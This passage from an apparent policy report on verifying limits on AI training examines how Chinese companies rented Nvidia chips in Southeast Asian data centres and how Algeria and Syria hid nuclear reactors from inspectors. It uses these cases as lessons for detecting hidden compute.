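The contractor found that the data centre's layout did not match the intended design. The core switches, which direct traffic inside the building, were not behind the firewalls, so the firewalls would not detect remote access. Experts had considered the encryption method "openly broken" two years before it was installed. The manufacturer had stopped supporting the firewalls in 2016, two years before the data centre opened. The contractor was highly confident that an outsider could easily intercept the data,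 and suggested that Huawei had made the security weak on purpose.

Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements, according to Computing's *Huawei Data Centre in Papua New Guinea exposes government's secret data*.

Australia competes with China for influence in Papua New Guinea and, as Capacity notes, has been hostile to Huawei, so it was not a neutral sponsor. Some of the findings have an innocent explanation. The firewalls were probably out of date because the equipment had waited four years for the data centre to open, and a lack of money explains the expired licences. But delay cannot explain an encryption method that was already broken when it was installed, or a layout that differed from the plan. Those faults could have been careless or deliberate. The published findings show what an intruder could have done, but they do not establish whether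 anyone did it or whether the faults were intended.

The same weakness would help anyone who wanted to run programs on the machines unnoticed, but they would have gained little from ageing government servers in a poorly maintained building.

The review came about because the host ran short of money, turned to the lender's rival for help, and let the rival's contractor inspect the site. If the hypothetical developer wanted to keep outsiders away, it would have to go on paying for maintenance long after construction.

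### Packages from other countries

Loans like Kenya's have become a smaller part of Chinese lending. Infrastructure projects have fallen from 75 per cent of China's overseas lending portfolio to less than 25 per cent, according to AidData's *Chasing China Executive Summary*. A growing share of lending to governments has also shifted from Eximbank and China Development Bank to state-owned commercial banks.

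South Korea has also lent money for Kenya's Konza City, as Citizen Digital's *Kenya gets Ksh.31B loan from Korea to finance Konza City project* reports. The United States has started a much broader scheme, the American AI Exports Program. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. An American company must lead each group. The US Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, is American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

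This is also a way to favour domestic suppliers, but it does not come with a loan. US officials promote the packages abroad, give them priority in export licence reviews and refer them to federal lenders. Being on the list does not guarantee a licence or financing.

Applicants must say which companies will build, own and operate the system, which is useful because the operator is often missing from the public record. But they do not have to name the end users, because they may not know them yet. Any check on who uses the chips has to come later, when a company applies for an export licence or sells the computing time.

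Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. It now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies can apply under a second phase for support for a single deal without offering the full package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway.

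In Kenya, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, also announced a private investment of more than $1 billion in 2024, centred on a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) describes difficulties with power supply, policy and public interest. In September 2026, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* still called the project Microsoft's most stalled in Africa.

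*Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, 2026) reports that electricity is a general problem for large data centres in Africa, which has just 0.6 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. One way to avoid relying on the grid is to generate power on site. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a plan by Amaco Energy Group to do this. Such a site would have no electricity bill for an auditor to check, though its power plant would be easy to spot.

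### The gap between a government data store and an AI data centre

Nobody has documented hidden AI training at the data centres in Port Moresby, Diamniadio or Konza, which are for storing government files and running ordinary software. Diamniadio opened with 1,000 terabytes of storage, which would fit on about fifty 20-terabyte hard disks in a single rack.

The floor area gives a rough idea of how much power Diamniadio could use. Data Center Dynamics reports 500 square metres of hosting space, while AidData describes four areas of 400 square metres each, or 1,600 in total. Assuming ordinary servers use 1 to 2 kilowatts per square metre, the hardware would need between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, or between 0.8 and 5 megawatts with 60 per cent added for cooling. That is about 11 to 15 megawatts less than the 16 megawatts needed by the hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s.

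Under a strict agreement, that gap is smaller than it looks. If somebody replaced all of Diamniadio's servers with H100s and kept the hardware's power use the same, the building could run 500 to 3,200 of them. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would take between nine days and two months to reach MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Such a conversion would be a major project. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, after Diamniadio's inauguration, so the host would have to import new chips. An eight-chip server might use as much power as two racks of ordinary servers, so the power supply and cooling inside the building would need upgrading too. The government would also have to move its own files elsewhere or keep them in the same space.

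## Data centres in Southeast Asia rented to Chinese companies

The government data centres funded by Chinese state loans are too small for much AI training. Chinese companies that want thousands of AI chips have instead rented commercial data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This is the best-documented case of developers getting computing capacity through host countries. Much of the renting happened openly, under contracts that were legal when signed.

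The region has plenty of room for such customers. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) cites an estimate by the property company Jones Lang LaSalle that the four countries had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data centre capacity, as much as London and Frankfurt combined. The hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s would need 16 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of that.

### From bank loan to rented chip

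In a typical arrangement, banks lend to a company that builds and operates data centres. The operator needs rent to repay the banks, so it looks for a large tenant. The operator or its tenant then buys the Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company can end up using chips that it could not import under US rules.

One good example is Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped to establish in 2017. In 2022 Bridge opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and in 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. The backers include California's pension fund for public employees.

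Bridge's nationality is hard to define. Its founders set it up in Singapore, according to Fortune (2026), and its financial backer is in Boston. But KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* describes it as a Chinese operator, alongside DayOne, the overseas unit of the Chinese company GDS. ByteDance is a major tenant of both. Any count of "Chinese" data centres depends on whether they are classified by owner, operator or tenant.

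The owner and user of a data centre are different companies much more often in Southeast Asia than in the United States. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero reports that technology companies built 48 per cent of live capacity in the United States for themselves, but only 16 per cent in Southeast Asia. The other 84 per cent in Southeast Asia is colocation, owned by American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with links to China, so identifying the owner reveals little about who uses the chips.

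According to Garcia Herrero, syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) for the region's data centres have totalled $48 billion since 2023. That is about $12 billion a year, and it covers all data centres, not only those rented to Chinese companies. Southeast Asian banks provided 31 per cent, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent.

The $48 billion total probably understates Chinese lending. Garcia Herrero also describes a syndicated loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in the region. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 per cent of the loan, which puts the full amount at about $29.5 billion. This loan can't be part of the $48 billion, because Chinese banks' 12 per cent share of that total is less than $6 billion. Together the two would come to over $77 billion, with Chinese banks providing about a third. Loans to operators are only part of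 the finance, because a large tenant can also borrow directly.

Smaller investors also took part. Huang and Lin interviewed Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, who put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. According to Ooi, the fund's pitch was that investors "should move fast before the rules tighten up".

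Lenders here had a reason to ask who would use the chips, because the tenant's nationality affected the chance of repayment. Vivian Wong of the research firm DC Byte told KrASIA that banks worried about financing a site for Chinese users, because the lease could fall through if those users were unable to get advanced chips. Banks that asked about this to protect their money would also have learned who the end user was.

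### Why Chinese companies rented abroad

Chinese chips are still a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero estimates that two of the best, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which is no longer Nvidia's most powerful chip. In April 2025 the US government also restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. Alibaba and ByteDance then moved more of their training to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times investigation. A data centre operator in Singapore told the newspaper that "it's all legally compliant", according to Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025).

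The operator was right about the law at the time. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that US export controls covered the physical chips but not renting time on them. A Chinese company could even have rented chips inside the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders.

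The US government could have acted earlier, because, as Tan points out, the Bureau of Industry and Security already had the authority to attach conditions on remote use to chip export licences. Not using that authority had some advantages for Washington, including sales for American companies, a view of what Chinese developers were doing, and the ability to threaten restrictions later. Supporters of controls replied that banning the sale of a chip to a customer makes no sense if the same customer is allowed to use it over a network. The Bureau's rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for much of this rental business.

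Before the rule, rented chips had become an important part of China's supply. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026. About two-thirds of the rental demand is for Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15 per cent of China's total. Tan describes rental contracts of five to seven years. Chinese companies also rented chips outside the region: in December 2025 Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s.

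Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore rose more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, to nearly a quarter of its quarterly revenue, according to Faisal. But billing addresses are poor evidence of where the chips are, because Singapore is small and many companies with regional headquarters there can have the servers delivered elsewhere. Trade figures are better evidence. Huang and Lin report that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024.

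### The New York Times count

In December 2026, The New York Times published the most detailed public attempt to measure the Chinese share. Its reporters examined investment filings, trade records and data from industry researchers. By Faisal's account, they found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in the four countries (34 per cent).

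The count could overstate the Chinese share because it includes any site built by a company with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. One small Chinese shareholder could be enough, even if every tenant is American. If the reporters judged customers company by company, a site with no Chinese tenants could also count because its owner serves ByteDance elsewhere. The count also gives a small data centre the same weight as a huge one, which could make the Chinese share look too large as well.

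Private companies rarely publish their leases, so the reporters will have missed some tenants, and "at least 29" is a fair description. The figure counts commercial links and doesn't estimate how many chips Chinese companies use.

Garcia Herrero measured capacity instead of counting sites and got a similar answer. Based on known owners and tenants, 32 per cent of the four countries' live capacity has links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. The buildings are known, but the gap suggests that nobody outside the industry knows who uses roughly 30 per cent of the region's capacity. Most of those tenants may be ordinary, but the gap is large enough to hide several sites of the size in the hypothetical case.

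The newspaper also found that by the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies that build, supply or run data centres in the region and have relationships with China. Almost half of the projects with Chinese links had received some form of American finance, and more than 300 financial firms had a stake in the business, according to Madata.GR's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news site's summary. Private deals have fewer disclosure requirements, so the true amount could be much higher.

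The $7.5 billion was invested in companies, some of which also work in other regions and for other customers, so it should not be read as the cost of the 29 data centres. It is also not the main source of finance, since the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the region's data centre industry has attracted about $50 billion from abroad. Faisal and Madata.GR both make clear that none of this investment was necessarily illegal. Some of the companies openly advertised their Chinese partnerships, and the American investors may have known what they were paying for.

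### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced a single deal from the factory to the final user, INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the report in detail.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of GB200 servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat bought the servers only after INF Tech, a customer Aivres had found, signed a contract to use them. By October 2025 the racks were in Jakarta. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract.

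The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to a PC Gamer article about a Wall Street Journal investigation that claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached a Chinese customer. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because it is an American company and the restrictions on Inspur did not extend to it. PC Gamer also says the chips made their way to China, which is misleading because they stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely.

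Lawyers told the newspaper that the deal was legal. Nvidia said its compliance staff had checked its partners before they received the chips. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers faced the same regulations. The companies that needed to know the end user seem to have known it, so there is little sign of deception, although the public had no way of finding out until journalists reported it.

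Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt an advanced model for a new purpose, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This is reasonable for the leading American companies, since OpenAI's site in Abilene had more than 40 times as many of the same chips a year ago, but it depends on what counts as an advanced model. If each chip matches a B200, the 2,304 chips equal about 5,200 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could do the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in a little over three weeks, and would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days.

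In 2025 the deal was an ordinary sale to a telecoms company. The chips total about 82 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold that the November 2026 rule sets for data centres serving Chinese companies. Under MIRI's draft, INF Tech's nationality would not matter, but inspectors would want to know what the company was training.

### The hard drives in Malaysia

Huang and Lin reported a different episode in June 2025 that did involve concealment. Early that March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

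The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once they had left. They chose to fly because sending so much data over the internet could have taken months. At a steady 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. They went home with far less data, several hundred gigabytes, which included the finished model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). At the same speed, 300 gigabytes would take less than seven hours to send.

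This difference matters to anyone hoping to detect remote training from network traffic, because the largest transfer never crossed the network. The Malaysian episode left traces in travel records, at customs and in the engineers' memories. Several people involved in such trips talked to the newspaper, which fits the earlier guess that people are the weak point of a secret project.

The arrangement mainly hid the user's identity. The Chinese company had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to check end users more strictly. Late in 2024 the data centre asked the Chinese company to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The Chinese company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The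 journalists found these details in the corporate registry.

The data centre's operator therefore knew who its customer was and helped to make this less obvious to others. An operator's records are much less useful to a chip seller if the operator wants to keep the customer. An auditor who asked only for the tenant's name would have got a true answer, the name of a real Malaysian company. To identify the developer, the auditor would also have had to ask who owned the company and paid its bills.

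A company doing nothing illegal may still hide its identity, because a nervous supplier could refuse to sell to a data centre with Chinese tenants, and the rules could change. At the time of the trip, no US rule clearly banned Chinese companies from training models on rented chips in Malaysia. Two months later, in May 2025, the US government warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese AI models. Huang and Lin note that several intermediaries usually separate the chip maker from the Chinese user, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking the rules.

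The scale was moderate. If each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, the developer had 2,400 chips, about a quarter as many as the hypothetical site. Those chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Megaspeed and its customers

In the cases of INF Tech and the Malaysian hard drives, journalists could establish where the chips were and roughly who used them. Neither has been established for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials allege that it diverted advanced chips to China. Megaspeed may instead have kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to a Chinese company, which would have been legal for most of Megaspeed's history. Much of the news coverage does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

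*Ownership.* Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), says the businesswoman Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Both dates could be right if an existing company took a new name and a new line of business. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, which left little time to find out who was behind it. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

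Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips over several years, according to the New York Times analysis that Faisal summarises. That would buy about 90,000 to 130,000 chips, at prices between the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid and the $31,250 that the MIRI draft gives for an H100. The real number depends on which chips Megaspeed bought and when, but it is clearly far more than the 2,304 in Jakarta and around ten times the number at the hypothetical site.

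The same analysis found that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and its financial backer. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) followed the financing through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Journalists who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity, but this is weak evidence, since a cloud company's machines are elsewhere and its staff may be too.

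The financing is more informative. An independent cloud company buys chips with its own or borrowed money and looks for customers. If one customer provides the money and also uses most of the chips, the cloud company is closer to a purchasing agent. Like that customer, the developer in the hypothetical case is the lender and main user of a data centre that somebody else owns on paper. But large customers often help to finance their suppliers, which is not inherently deceptive. The important question is whether Megaspeed told Nvidia and its other suppliers who the chips were for.

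Singapore's authorities have confirmed that they are investigating something close to this, namely possible corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The US Commerce Department began its own investigation in late 2024 and later passed it to the Justice Department. The New York Times also reported that US intelligence agencies believed Huang was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated Huang over ties to China. Even if the intelligence agencies were right about Huang, that would not establish who used the chips.

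Megaspeed denies breaking any law. In a December 2025 statement, it said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites or reviewed its business over six months and found no evidence that it had illegally transferred chips. Nvidia has said it thoroughly investigated the claims of diversion and "debunked" them.

These replies deserve some weight, because finding the right number of chips in the right building is good evidence against smuggling. But the statement is Megaspeed's own account of what the inspectors concluded. An inspection also covers only the days on which it takes place, and a quick count can be wrong, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests. Inspecting the hardware would also not reveal an undisclosed remote user.

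On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it was investigating its own chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put the company on the trade blacklist on 23 November, and that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's investigation would continue. Nvidia has removed Megaspeed from its partner network.

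Megaspeed defended itself by citing an inspection by the Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department has therefore either learned something new or changed its view of the old evidence. However, a blacklisting is an administrative decision, so the department does not have to prove its case in court first.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. This is the most direct evidence so far that restricted chips reached a site in China connected with Megaspeed's founder. Showing that Megaspeed bought those chips would require serial numbers or shipping records. Megaspeed's very large purchases are well established and its financial link to Alibaba is well reported, but the diversion of its chips to China remains an allegation, which the company denies.

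Sales records are enough to trace the chips to their owner, the company in Singapore, but not to establish who used them.

### What each party hid

In May 2026, US authorities publicly named a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme. They alleged that it had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. The case resembles the national cloud because a national AI programme is also a plausible reason for buying many chips. But if the allegation is true, the chips went to other companies, whereas in the national cloud they would stay in a government project and serve a hidden user.

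| Case | Hidden fact | People who did not know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance at Bridge's site in Malaysia | None known | None known | Lawful at the time |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | None known, though the deal was not public | The public | Lawful at the time, according to lawyers |
| Hard drives in Malaysia | The user, behind a local company | Probably the chip sellers | Well reported, legal position unclear |
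| Megaspeed's link with Alibaba | Possibly the main user | Possibly the suppliers | Under investigation in Singapore |
| Megaspeed's alleged diversion | The chips' location | Sellers and US officials | Alleged and denied |
| The Bangkok company | The servers' destination | Sellers and US officials | Alleged |

None of these cases involved a secret building or AI training disguised as another kind of computing. There was little need for either, because in 2025 there was no limit on AI training for a Chinese company to break by training a model in Malaysia. An agreement that capped training runs would give developers a reason to hide the purpose of their computing as well, so these cases may be a poor guide to what developers would do under one. The list is also biased towards cases that left records or had insiders who talked.

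### Why host countries want the business

The host governments did not share Washington's view that renting to Chinese companies was a loophole. After the article about the hard drives, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). It added that data centres in Malaysia were free to make their own commercial decisions, and that Malaysian law did not class servers with AI chips as controlled goods. But it called evading export controls illegal and offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade.

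China's foreign ministry said it told Chinese companies to follow local law and that it opposed any attempt to force other countries to restrict cooperation with China. A host country that wants investment from both sides has good reason to give an answer like Malaysia's, which offers something to each.

Singapore's approach is easier to enforce. The government says it has no legal duty to apply other countries' export controls, but it will not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around them. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. The servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the government did not know their final destination. In such cases Singapore only has to show that somebody lied to a supplier in Singapore, without deciding whether a sale to China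 breaks US law. The Megaspeed investigation seems to follow the same approach.

It would not have touched the INF Tech deal, in which nobody is known to have lied.

Hosts compete for data centres because they expect investment and a place in a growing industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Asian governments offered tax breaks, discounts on land and easy access to power and water. The region also has good fibre connections and lies between the large digital markets of North and South Asia. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars in pledges from American and Chinese technology companies. Tan expects the region's colocation market to grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

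Some economists doubt that the benefits will last. *The AI boom is lifting economies across Asia* (Ang, 2026) quotes Danny Quah, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, as saying that the region was having a "sugar rush". Quah argued that the region supplies power, resources and supporting semiconductors while the leading-edge work happens elsewhere. If he is right, a host country could use its electricity to train other countries' models and gain few skills.

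*O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes the strain that data centres put on local resources in Malaysia. On 4 September 2026 Thailand suspended the construction of 49 data centres while regulators drafted new rules on safety and the use of resources. These concerns applied whoever the tenants were, but such rules could still help with oversight, because a regulator that has to approve a site's power supply learns how large the site is.

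Losing Chinese tenants would hurt some host countries much more than others. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 per cent of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. American companies might take over some of the space, but they build more of their own data centres and may not want a site designed for ByteDance. Tan also warns that hosts will resent American rules about who may use data centres on their territory, and that operators might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks.

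That threat is not very credible yet, because China is short of advanced chips and has few to export. The hosts also depend on one American supplier, Nvidia, which told local partners after the new rule that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A host government can decide who may rent space in its data centres, but for now it needs American permission to install the best chips there.

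## Secret nuclear reactors in Algeria and Syria

The Chinese companies in Malaysia and Indonesia rented space in buildings that were no secret, but Algeria and Syria each hid a whole nuclear reactor while foreigners helped to build it. China supplied Algeria's reactor under a contract from 1983, and North Korea reportedly helped Syria to build one from 2001. Neither host reported its reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Syria broke a binding agreement by not reporting, whereas Algeria had never promised to report such a reactor.

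### Algeria's reactor at Ain Oussera

Burr (2007), in *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*, traces the affair through declassified American documents. The reactor stood on a high plateau 130 kilometres south of Algiers. American satellites photographed its construction only months before the Washington Times reported, in April 1991, that China was helping Algeria develop nuclear weapons.

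The US State Department could have known about the Algerian reactor much earlier. In 1988 Richard Kennedy, its ambassador for nuclear matters, received several papers about the deal. He sent them to the department's intelligence bureau, which mislaid them until March 1991. The papers included at least part of the contract, which gave the reactor's thermal power as 15 megawatts, according to *Algeria* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2001).

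Analysts in Washington disagreed about what the reactor was for, and much of the argument was about its cooling towers. The towers looked large enough for a reactor of up to 50 megawatts, which could have made enough plutonium for at least one weapon a year. Military intelligence also cited an anti-aircraft battery nearby and the lack of power lines. State Department analysts were less convinced. The battery had been there only during the Gulf War, and China had built other research reactors with more cooling than they needed, as Albright and Hinderstein note. In late June the US government still could not explain the towers.

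Algeria's prime minister, Mouloud Hamrouche, said the project had never been secret, because the official gazette had announced it. Albright and Hinderstein's institute searched the gazette for 1982 to 1986 and found no such announcement. After the exposure, Algerian television showed a two-hour documentary filmed partly inside the reactor building. The US embassy thought the documentary would have been more convincing if Algeria had made it before the foreign press reports.

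Still, Algeria had broken no inspection agreement. It had belonged to the IAEA since 1963, according to the IAEA's country record, but membership alone does not oblige a country to open its nuclear sites. That duty comes mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all their nuclear material. Algeria joined only in 1995. The IAEA's *Agreement of 23 February 1989* (1989) covered a small reactor that Argentina had supplied, not Ain Oussera.

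China was not bound by the NPT either, since it did not join until 1992. It said that nobody had raised safeguards in 1983 because China was not yet a member of the IAEA. Albright and Hinderstein mention that China committed in 1984 to export nuclear technology only under safeguards. That was a year after the contract but two years before construction began, so China had plenty of time to ask Algeria to accept inspections.

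Both governments agreed to inspections within weeks of the newspaper story. The IAEA's *Agreement of 27 February 1992* (1992) covers the reactor, the fuel and heavy water from China, and any nuclear material that the reactor uses or produces. It bans all military use of these items. It covers other buildings only while they hold any of these materials. One such building was a laboratory of shielded rooms, called hot cells, where technicians could cut up used fuel and perhaps extract plutonium from it. An American official told Albright and Hinderstein that Algeria had resisted including the laboratory in the agreement. Including it would have given inspectors almost continuous access.

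A broader agreement, covering all of Algeria's nuclear material, took effect in January 1997. A Spanish intelligence report said that Algeria's first declaration omitted about 3 kilograms of enriched uranium, among other items. Albright and Hinderstein call such omissions relatively common. They could not establish whether Algeria had ever had a weapons programme. Inspectors can check a country's current uranium stock much more easily than they can discover what its government intended in 1983.

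### Syria's building at Dair Alzour

Syria had clearer duties than Algeria because it was already an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement when construction began at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates, in 2001. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Over the next seven weeks, Syria removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest.

Member states told the IAEA about the alleged reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the bombing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) describes what followed. Inspectors visited the site for one day, 23 June 2008, and could enter every building still standing. They proposed a second visit in July, but Syria postponed it and said in August that any further steps had to wait for the laboratory results. The IAEA sent the results in October and asked to see three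 other locations that member states had linked to the site, but received no reply to that request. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those locations soon after the IAEA first asked to visit them. The IAEA accepted that this work might have had nothing to do with the reactor.

Syria said the building was a military site connected with missiles and denied any nuclear cooperation with North Korea. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compares Syria's explanations with the evidence.

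| Evidence | Syria's explanation | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Particles of processed uranium in the soil samples | They came from the Israeli missiles | Unlikely, given their form and distribution |
| River pumps and pipes | They supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 km away | Before the bombing they were not connected to the plant, and they could cool a 25-megawatt reactor |
| Electricity supply | Too unreliable for a reactor | Possibly sufficient, with high-voltage equipment buried on site |
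| Large purchases of barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding | For radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | Shipping documents gave another purpose, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing |

Some of Syria's objections were reasonable. It pointed out that one sample contained three uranium particles while four others, taken within 30 metres, contained none. The IAEA also admitted that the pumps, graphite and barite could have had non-nuclear uses. But the pipes are hard to dismiss. One ran from the building back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would require. After the bombing, Syria removed part of it and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

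The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. According to a footnote, absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so the IAEA has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors declared Syria in breach that June and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

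### Findings since 2024

The IAEA made little progress until 2024, when it took samples at the three related locations. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that one location had many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new government promised the inspectors unrestricted access.

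In July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about a storage site that the agency had not known about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a secret arrangement brokered by the United States and reports that Israel had been watching the site for two years. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). Syria had made the fuel at its own plant.

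The IAEA says excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (quoted in Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). News reports differ on whether the IAEA still describes the site as "very likely" a reactor, but its new report lists the reactor among the facilities that Syria should have declared. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Board agreed by consensus on 9 September that Syria was no longer in breach.

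Foreign involvement in the project remains less certain than the reactor itself. The building resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in size and type, and American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had helped. But *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said in September that nobody had asked him to investigate the connection further. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026) records that Britain told the Board it still wanted to learn where the uranium came from. An investigation can therefore satisfy the inspectors examining the host country while leaving the supplier largely unexamined.

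### How the IAEA gets access

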